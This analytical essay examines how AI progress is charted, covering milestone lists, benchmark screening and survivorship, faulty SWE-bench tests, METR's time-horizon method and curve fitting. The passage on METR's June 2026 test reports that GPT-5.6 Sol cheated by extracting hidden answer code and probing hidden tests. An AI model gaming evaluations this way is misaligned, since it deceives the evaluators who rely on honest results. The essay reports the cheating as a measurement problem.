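Mollick describes AI progress both as a series of leaps and as a steady trend. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (One Useful Thing, autumn 2026), he called the gains on METR's time horizon "startlingly regular" and counted eight doublings, from four minutes of human work to 17 hours. His list of leaps marks changes in how people used AI, while the doublings measure the length of the tasks it could finish.

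Choosing milestones afterwards also leaves a lot of room for choice. Segreto's count of flagship models, described above, implies about 45 releases a year at the pace of early 2026. There are 14,190 ways to pick three turning points from 45 releases. Many of these selections are evenly spaced, while others speed up or slow down. A regular pattern in such a list is informative only if the person who made the list had a rule for what to include.

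### Milestones that define their own spacing

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis tries to turn a list of milestones into a measurement. He starts with 128 events since humans domesticated fire. They come from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, Modis himself with a colleague, a few other scientists who added one or two each, and ChatGPT, whose 25 suggestions Modis checked and edited. He groups events that lie close together into 14 "canonical" milestones, the last two being the Internet (1995) and AI (2023).

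He defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds to human society multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all 14 are equally important, so that the complexity of milestone *i* is

Δ*C*ᵢ = *I*/Δ*T*ᵢ

where *I* is the shared importance and Δ*T*ᵢ is the number of years to the next milestone. With *I* set to 1, the recent values are as follows.

| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | "Complexity" |
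|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1458 | 311 | 0.003 |
| Industrial revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1896 | 55 | 0.018 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.023 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI | 2023 | unknown | unknown |

(The dates are averages over each cluster of events, which is why some look odd.)

Modis plots these values against milestone number (1, 2, 3 and so on) and fits a bell-shaped curve, which is the slope of a logistic curve. The fit has an *R*² of 0.985, so the curve accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the 13 known values. The curve peaks between the Internet and AI. Modis concludes that complexity is about to decline and that the next milestone of comparable importance will come around 2050 to 2052.

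The only measurements in this calculation are dates. Nobody has measured the complexity of the Internet. Its value of 0.036 is 1 divided by the 28 years between the Internet and the next milestone, AI. In 2022 Modis had expected AI by 2033. If it had arrived that year, the gap would have been 38 years and the Internet's complexity would have been 0.026, about a quarter lower, even though the Internet itself would have been the same. Modis notes this effect himself. AI's own complexity can't be calculated until someone decides what the next milestone is.

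The high *R*² therefore shows only that a bell-shaped curve fits the sequence of gaps, and a curve without a peak fits it almost as well. If each milestone adds 60% more complexity than the one before, *R*² for the same 13 values is about 0.98, and the next milestone would come around 2040. The bell-shaped curve predicts that complexity is about to fall and the other predicts that it will keep rising, but they differ by less than one percentage point in how much of the variation they explain.

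*R*² is also a weak test here, because the older milestones all have values close to zero and barely affect it. On a logarithmic scale, where those milestones count fully, the 60% rule fits badly and Modis's curve does better. The evidence for a peak on that scale comes from the latest gaps. The three gaps that start with the Renaissance, the industrial revolution and modern physics are each about 0.4 times as long as the gap before. The next two are 0.8 and 0.64 times as long as the gaps before them. If Modis had dated AI from 2012, when deep learning took off, the last gap would have been 17 years, or 0.39 times the one before, which matches the earlier pattern. He dates milestones from when society felt their impact, which favours 2023, but the apparent peak is sensitive to that rule.

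Memory could produce much the same list. Suppose important events have always happened at a constant rate, and the chance that people remember an event is inversely proportional to its age. The expected number of remembered events between *T*₁ and *T*₂ years ago is then proportional to ln(*T*₂/*T*₁), so every doubling of age contains the same expected number. With one event per doubling, the list would contain events from 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 years ago. History would seem to accelerate towards the present, whatever year someone drew up the list.

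Modis's milestones look much like this. In 2023, the last five before AI were 28, 72, 127, 254 and 565 years old. Going back to fire, each milestone is between 1.8 and 2.7 times as old as the one after it, with one exception. A real acceleration towards our own time would produce the same ratios, so we can't tell from the list which explanation is right.

Modis acknowledges that people may have forgotten some important milestones, but he replies that events of the very highest importance are likely to be remembered. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period short enough that people are unlikely to have forgotten a major one. The second reply is better, but forgetting is only part of the problem, because people today also decide which events count as most important. Modis recounts being told that he should have included Facebook, and he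 wonders whether anyone will know what it was in a thousand years.

### Benchmarks that start near zero

Benchmarks don't depend on anyone's memory, and the date a model first passes a given score is usually recorded. But their designers choose the questions, and a test that current models can already pass is of little use for comparing future ones. Designers therefore often try candidate questions on leading models and discard those the models answer correctly.

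Keeping only the questions that a current model gets wrong can lower its score substantially. Suppose a test designer has 1,000 candidate questions. The model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 500 easy ones and a 10% chance for each of 500 hard ones, so it would score about 50% on the whole pool. The designer gives it one attempt at each question and keeps only those it gets wrong, which leaves about 50 easy questions and 450 hard ones. On a second attempt at these 500, the same model would score about 18%.

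Now suppose that the next model answers 95% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones.

| | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the 500 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 50% | 18% |
| Next model | 62.5% | 36.5% |

The next model scores a quarter higher than the earlier one on the whole pool of questions, but twice as high on the published benchmark. Screening has removed most of the easy questions, on which the two models are about equally good, so the benchmark score depends mostly on the hard ones, on which the next model is much better.

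The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI screened questions this way for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions they released in January 2025. They rejected questions that leading models could answer, and the models they tested at launch all scored below 10%. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI reported 26.6% for its deep research tool. The tool could search the web and run code, which the launch models had not been able to do, so the rise reflected both a better model and different test conditions.

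Screening is sensible design, but it makes the launch score an artificial starting point, so the rise from that score doesn't measure how fast AI is improving. Because scores on every new benchmark start near the bottom, a chart of several benchmarks will show one steep climb after another, even if growth in the underlying ability is constant or slowing.

Companies also choose which benchmarks to show when they announce a model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi lists the nine benchmarks in OpenAI's graphs for GPT-6.2 and describes the graphs as "somewhat selected" to show that OpenAI's models reach a given score at a much lower price than Anthropic's. Eight of the nine have a version number in their names, and four of these are at version 2 or higher. A score on version 2 of a test doesn't extend the trend line from version 1 unless someone has run the same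 models on both. One of the nine is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't check when its first milestone came or how hard that milestone was.

The need for automatic grading also restricts the choice of tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this creates "a sort of selection bias" towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy ones. If models improve faster at clear-cut tasks, milestones drawn from benchmarks will come more often than those drawn from ordinary work.

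### Why benchmark lifetimes look shorter than they are

To argue that AI progress is speeding up, people sometimes list how long various benchmarks lasted before models saturated them. Such a list normally includes only saturated benchmarks, so it leaves out slow ones, especially recent ones.

Suppose designers release five benchmarks at the start of every year from 2021 to 2025. In each year's batch, one benchmark saturates after one year, another after two, and so on up to five. The true average lifetime is always three years. Someone counts the saturated benchmarks at the start of 2026.

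| Released at the start of | Lifetimes of those saturated by the start of 2026 | Average of these | Still unsaturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 years | 3.0 years | 0 |
| 2022 | 1, 2, 3, 4 years | 2.5 years | 1 |
| 2023 | 1, 2, 3 years | 2.0 years | 2 |
| 2024 | 1, 2 years | 1.5 years | 3 |
| 2025 | 1 year | 1.0 year | 4 |

The 15 saturated benchmarks lasted 2.3 years on average, which understates the true figure by more than a fifth. The column of averages is even more misleading. Models in the example don't saturate new benchmarks any faster than old ones, but the average falls by half a year with each batch, and a straight line through the column reaches zero in 2027. The averages fall because the list includes only benchmarks that are already saturated, so one released in 2025 can appear only if it lasted no more than a year.

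Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored. The usual remedy is to count each benchmark for as long as it has been observed. In the example, all 25 benchmarks were observed for at least a year, and five reached saturation at one year, so 80% survived. Of the survivors, 16 were observed for a second year, and four of those, or a quarter, reached saturation. That lowers the estimated surviving share from 80% to 60%. The same steps give 40% after three years, 20% after four and none after five. These figures imply an average lifetime of three years, which is correct.

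A simpler check is to compare batches at the same age. In every batch, one in five benchmarks was saturated within a year, so lifetimes were not getting shorter. If real benchmarks were being saturated faster, that share would rise from batch to batch. This check requires someone to list the benchmarks when they are released, including the obscure ones that nobody mentions again.

When a benchmark's lifetime ends is also partly a matter of definition. Mollick writes that METR's benchmark "ran out" when METR could no longer measure the best models with its existing tasks, which is a limit of the tasks and not a score that any model reached. He still uses GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that no longer separates the best models, to measure how quickly the same ability becomes cheaper. He reports that the cost of one correct answer has fallen from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a factor of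 750.

### When the test stops improving before the models do

A run of similar scores can look like a plateau in ability. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. To solve one, a model must fix a fault and pass automatic tests. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in the autumn of 2025, Willison noted that the leading scores were 77.9% for that model, 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

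The three scores span 1.7 points, which is eight or nine problems out of 500. A single score near 77% has a sampling error of about 1.9 points, so the three results hardly differ. Willison posted them five days before Opus 4.5 came out, in the month that he and others later named as the turning point for coding agents.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 benchmark problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. If a model that scored 77% also solved none of the faulty problems, it solved about 92% of the sound ones.

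So a model at 77% had only about 7 points left to gain by honest means, although there seemed to be room on the chart for 23. An S-curve fitted to the scores would probably have shown a real ceiling, but the tests would have caused it, so a forecaster could not have used it to judge how much better AI could become at programming.

The audit doesn't give an exact ceiling. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and a model that remembers the expected solution can pass even a faulty test. This raises scores, while faulty tests lower them, and the net effect may differ between models. The 59.4% applies only to problems that models tended to fail, so it can't be extended to the rest of the benchmark. OpenAI had an interest in the result because its own models competed on the test, but the problems are public and anyone can inspect them.

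### Thresholds fixed in advance

Defenders of milestones can answer most of these objections by writing down the threshold before the result is known. They then can't change it to fit the data, and a missed date stays on the record. The event also counts whether or not it felt important when it happened.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, comes close to this ideal. Its organisers write new problems for people every year and don't screen them against AI, and a gold medal was a well-known target for AI researchers years before any system came near it. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. In 2025, its entry scored 35, which met the gold standard. Neither date was chosen in hindsight, but two results a year apart are little evidence of whether milestones arrive at regular intervals.

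A milestone should specify the test conditions as well as the score. ARC Prize, which runs a series of abstract puzzle benchmarks, offered a grand prize in 2024 for scoring 85% on its original test with limited computing. That December it reported that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% using very large amounts of computing, and 75.7% within the cost limit for its public leaderboard. The higher score exceeded 85% but did not meet the prize's limit on computing. A timeline that recorded the milestone only as "85% on ARC" could defensibly date it to December 2024 or list it as not yet reached.

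Vague wording can undo the benefit of choosing a milestone early. In January 2026, Willison predicted that within the year it would "become undeniable that LLMs write good code". In September he judged that this had happened, but he had never named a test that the prediction could fail. He also predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents, meaning a serious failure after many ignored warnings. He later wrote that there had been plenty of trouble with agent security, but that the exact disaster he had in mind hadn't really happened. Another person could have judged either prediction the other way.

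In an earlier study, Modis forecast that the next milestone would come around 2033, without saying what it would be. He later suggested AI as one candidate, and when ChatGPT and its rivals spread, he counted AI as that milestone and concluded that it had arrived ten years early. But because the original forecast didn't specify an event, someone who thought AI less important than the Internet could have said that the milestone hadn't arrived and the forecast was still open.

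Passing even a precise threshold is less informative about a model's ability on other tasks if companies train the model specifically to pass it. A threshold can also become irrelevant, as a chess rating did once computers had far surpassed every human player. Someone also has to choose which thresholds to record, and a forecaster who registers fifty but later charts only the ten that arrived on time is selecting them with hindsight. The dates are usable as evidence only if the forecaster publishes the full list, including thresholds that were reached late or not at all.

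## How the time-horizon trend is built and where it stops measuring

Forecasters can choose a time-horizon threshold in advance, such as a 50% horizon of 167 hours (one working month), and predict when a model will first reach it. How much that date means depends on how METR estimates the hours.

### From human times to a trend line

METR first times skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average would be five. If nobody completes a task, a researcher estimates its length.

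The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are software actions that take a person up to about a minute, 157 come from a collection called HCAST and mostly take between a minute and 16 hours, and five are research-engineering problems from a set called RE-Bench. Each model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

METR then fits a separate curve to each model's results. In the form that METR set out in March 2026, the chance that a model succeeds at a task of length *t* is

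*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

This is the logistic curve described earlier for benchmark scores, with ability and difficulty both expressed as logarithms of task length. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

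*H*ₚ = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so its log odds are +1.386 and −1.386. With *t* in hours, *β* ln *h* = 1.386 and *β*(ln *h* − ln 16) = −1.386. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *β* = 1, so *h* = 4. The model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Real curves can be much flatter. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour.

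The last step is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *T*/*D*

*T* is a model's release date in days, *a* is a constant and *D* is the doubling time. If the four-hour model came out a year after a model with a 30-minute horizon, the horizon doubled three times in 365 days, so *D* is about 122 days. With more than two models, METR finds the line that comes closest to all of them.

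### Why the doubling time depends on the window

METR has published several doubling times, and they differ by more than a factor of two. The earliest in the table comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR. The others come from Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR released in January 2026.

| Version | Release dates of the models | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
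|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Changing the tasks moved the long-run figure by only 11 days. Starting the line in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halved it.

The choice of doubling time shifts the forecast by up to 15 months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of 12 hours, and reaching 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. A model would get there in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in June 2027 at 131 days, and in April 2028 at 207 days.

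The horizon has not grown at one constant rate since 2019, so the estimated rate depends on the window used. Recent models lie on a steeper line than older ones, and including the older ones lowers the slope. A short window shows a change of pace sooner, but each model in it affects the slope more. If the newest model's true horizon is half the published figure, the record contains one fewer doubling, out of about 12 since 2019 or about seven since 2024.

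*METR Time Horizons* fits one trend line to models from 2024 and 2025 and another to models from 2025 alone. It reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for these recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Its chart also includes a path on which growth returns to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. People who pick a window after looking at the chart will tend to start it at the latest bend, which makes the recent pace look better established than it is.

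METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed large changes to the software that connects a model to its tools, so any trend line that starts with those models still depends on the older estimates. In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors says it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the slope is about the same either way.

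A rough check suggests that the choice of GPT-2 value affects the doubling time a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out six years after GPT-2 and has a horizon of about an hour. A line through only these two models gives a doubling time of 172 days with the lower GPT-2 value and 215 days with the higher one. Including the models in between shrinks that gap, and both figures are far from 89 days.

### Errors in the human times

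The human task times are noisy. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed were an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". METR's author concedes that a different group could give different results, since top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

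METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, reasoning that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But someone who works for six hours without finishing has still shown that the task takes them more than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (November 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

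If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every model's true horizon is 2.3 times its measured one. Because the trend line is fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, correcting this error raises the whole line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so the date at which a model can do a real month of work comes about three and a half months earlier at 89 days per doubling, or eight months earlier at 207.

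Errors that grow with task length are more damaging because they change the slope. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured human times. Suppose the estimates are right for 15-minute tasks but twice too long for tasks listed at eight hours. An apparent rise from 15 minutes to eight hours would then be four doublings instead of five, and a measured doubling time of 89 days should be 111. ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the opposite direction. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Testing this would require data on who attempted which tasks, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

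### Few long tasks

The original suite had about 170 tasks, but only 14 of them took people between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from around the time METR scored Claude Opus 4.5, points out that leading models' time horizons were in this range for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed around 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that took two to four hours. Most of those six came from cybersecurity contests, so a weakness in one subject may have lowered the whole estimate.

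Adding tasks in 2026 moved this problem to longer horizons. When METR dropped the tasks whose contents are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench problems, including one that Opus 4.6 passed every time and Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation problems.

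METR's confidence intervals reflect this sensitivity. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts with replacement, and refitting the curve each time. On the original suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper ends are so high because some samples contain few long tasks that the model fails. The fitted curve then crosses 50% success beyond the longest task, where there are no data to constrain it.

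METR's author means these intervals literally. He writes that he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to fail the same tasks, but he sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead. He still trusts the long-run slope, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours, a factor of several thousand, and errors of a factor of two have little effect on a slope measured over that range.

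### The regularisation error and other choices of curve

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit also contained a mistake. It subtracted a penalty that grew with *β*². Statisticians use such penalties, a technique called regularisation, to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too long. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too short. Fixing the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

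The mistake also made the trend slightly too steep, because it stretched the chart at both ends. Cutting the newest model's time horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. Over the roughly seven doublings since 2024, that would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by about four days.

The shape of the curve has a larger effect. A logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so even a few such failures flatten the fit. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was much steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

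In its March analysis, METR tried about a dozen alternatives, some with other curves and some with no fixed curve. It also tested other ways of treating the tasks.

| Change to the analysis | Recent models' 50% horizon | Their 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A different success curve | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | down 40% for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most models | down for most |
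| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | down 10–15% | little change |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | down about 30%, but possibly 0–60% | up about 20%, but possibly 0–50% |

Almost every change lowers the 50% horizon, so METR's headline figures for the newest models are more likely to be too high than too low. Correcting for noise lowers the horizon because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones METR overestimated. The reductions can't simply be added together, because capping long tasks and correcting for noise address the same problem. Most of the results stay within the published intervals, and METR's researcher thinks the selection of tasks matters more than any of these choices.

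### Does the method guarantee a straight line?

*How to game the METR plot* argues, more fundamentally, that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a model that solves one more task will almost automatically continue the trend. As evidence, it shows that the straight line still appears when it ignores which tasks each model passed and uses only overall accuracy, with *β* fixed at 0.7.

A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the exponential appears because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly in the logarithm of their length, and models' raw scores on them have risen roughly linearly over time. The employee said the logistic curve isn't the cause, since a crude straight-line fit and many other curves also give an exponential.

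Suppose, for example, that a suite has ten tasks, taking 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 minutes, and each model passes every task up to some length and none beyond it. A model that passes five tasks has a horizon of about 32 minutes, one that passes six has a horizon of about 64, and one that passes seven has a horizon of about 128. If models solve one more task each year, the horizon doubles each year.

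But the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that models will solve one more task each year. If they gained one task in the first year, none in the second and three in the third, the line would bend. Another commenter also said that whether a newly solved task continues the trend depends on when a model solves it. So the steady pace is a finding about the models, while its exponential form comes from METR's logarithmic scale.

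METR's later analysis supports part of the critique. A METR researcher left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it, and the curve that predicted best used a single slope for all models. With a single slope, a model's horizon is nearly the same as its overall score, converted into hours of human work. The conversion assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, which is only roughly true. A reanalysis of METR's data without the very short tasks found that average success still fell by 7 or 8 percentage points with each doubling of task length, but length explained only about half the variation between tasks, compared with 83% in the full set.

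The critique's title refers to the worry that companies could train their models on problems similar to METR's. HCAST's documentation describes the topic of every task, so a company could do this, perhaps without meaning to improve its place on METR's chart. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered, so passing one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The comparison with private tasks suggests that most models hadn't benefited much from seeing published tasks, but it doesn't rule out this kind of training, because a company can train on a private task's topic without having seen the task. METR's author accepts that companies can turn anything a computer can grade into training material. METR would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which he calls hard.

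### Past the end of the scale

None of the tasks in METR's March 2026 suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and few come close. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of its original tasks took eight hours or less and that it needed longer ones. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked for tasks of 16 hours to five days. It also criticized METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, and argued that these tools did more than better models to make AI so much more capable during 2025. If that is right, METR's chart leaves out some of the progress that programmers noticed.

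In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current estimates. METR put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. That estimate is compatible with growth that was slowing down, holding steady or speeding up, so from this point the chart could no longer show which was happening.

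The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at the 50% level. He is right that models still fail often enough to leave plenty of room to measure improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. But METR can't make much use of that room, because it takes the 80% horizon from the same two-number curve as the 50% horizon. A model that improves on very hard tasks can flatten its curve and so appear to get worse at 80%.

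Measuring horizons at higher success rates takes far more data. A METR author thinks that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Timing one person once on each of 300 forty-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

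A different problem, cheating, arose in June 2026 when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

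| How METR treated cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of at least 24, or about 4.6 doublings. That equals 13 months of progress on METR's trend line with a doubling time of 89 days, and 20 months on the one with 131 days. Each rule for scoring cheating has a clear flaw. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success rewards the model for finding the answer instead of doing the work. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

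METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge a model, but it means that Sol can't count as evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to judge Sol. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

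### The November 2026 update

METR replaced part of this account on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. The post's full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Its appendices cover how METR estimated task difficulty, checks on the time horizon, and the modelling of a separate measure called the MCI.

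Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite contains more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The article summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review and gives the original chart's doubling time as four months instead of seven, so its details deserve some caution. It reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially and that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

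Adding longer tasks lets METR measure longer time horizons, but the lengths of those tasks are less certain. METR estimates how long they would take people, and such estimates have often been wrong by a factor of two or more. Random errors partly cancel out across many tasks, but a shared bias wouldn't. If the new tasks take half as long as METR thinks, a horizon that depends on them is one doubling too high, which is three to four months of progress at the recent pace.

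METR's staff scored at least one of the open-ended tasks themselves. They asked models to design new evaluations of AI and judged none of the results useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now earn the grade "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Grades like these can show whether AI is improving, but not how fast. Matt Putz, one of the post's contributors, expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

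## Exponential, S-curve or faster: what the fitted curves can tell apart

Even if METR could measure every time horizon exactly, a forecaster would still have to choose a curve to draw through the results. METR draws an exponential. Critics have drawn an S-curve that levels off at a few hours, and other forecasters have drawn a curve that reaches infinity within four years. Each can closely fit the results available when it was drawn.

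### Why early results cannot fix a ceiling

An S-curve for the time horizon *h* at date *t* has the form

*h*(*t*) = *L*/(1 + *e*^(−(*t* − *t*₀)/*s*))

where *L* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the inflection point and *s* sets the speed of growth. Long before *t*₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost exactly

*h*(*t*) ≈ *L* *e*^(−*t*₀/*s*) × *e*^(*t*/*s*)

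This is an exponential with a doubling time of 0.69*s*. The ceiling *L* and the inflection point *t*₀ affect it only through the product *L* *e*^(−*t*₀/*s*), so early data can determine that product but not *L* and *t*₀ separately. The early curve looks the same if the ceiling is twice as high and the inflection comes one doubling time later, or if the ceiling is 32 times as high and the inflection comes five doubling times later.

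When the S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. The two percentages are always equal, so at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, the S-curve is 50% below the exponential, or one doubling behind. Suppose the horizon is about one hour at month 0 and doubles every four months.

| Month | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling of 1,024 hours | S-curve, ceiling of 32 hours |
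|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 32 | 31 | 16 |
| 28 | 128 | 114 | 26 |
| 36 | 512 | 341 | 30 |

At month 12, the curve with the low ceiling is 20% below the exponential. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes, roughly a factor of two in each direction. With errors of that size, an estimate for a single model would hardly be enough to detect even the low ceiling before month 20, when the horizon is already gaining fewer hours each month than before.

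One reason METR gives for not fitting S-curves is that small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes". It also calls the S-curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the absence of slowing is evidence only against low ceilings. If the best model's horizon is no more than 30% below the exponential, the S-curve's ceiling must be at least 3.3 times that horizon, and it could be a thousand times that horizon.

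### An S-curve that had already turned

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the 50% horizons of the 15 models that had led METR's chart, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They put the curve's inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, whereas METR's original paper had put the inflection point of such a curve far in the future.

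They don't state the ceiling, but the inflection date is enough to estimate it, because an S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on the inflection date, 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes. A least-squares fit to the five leading models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, with the inflection held at that date, gives about 210 minutes. On this curve, the 50% horizon would never pass roughly three and a half hours.

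Ge and colleagues also built a model with two parts:

*h* = *γ*₁ × *b*(*t*) × (1 + *γ*₂ × *r*(*t*))

Here *b* is the ability of the underlying language model, *r* is the ability added by training it to reason, and the constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each contributes. For models without reasoning, *r* is zero. When both parts are S-curves, the base part reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning part in June 2026. On this account, base models had begun to level off just as reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the total rising.

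They also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves joined from short pieces) for the two parts, and compared all the fits by mean squared error. Its square root is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit minimised | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Error in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both S-curves | Error on individual tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
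| METR's exponential | Error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, both splines | Error on individual tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
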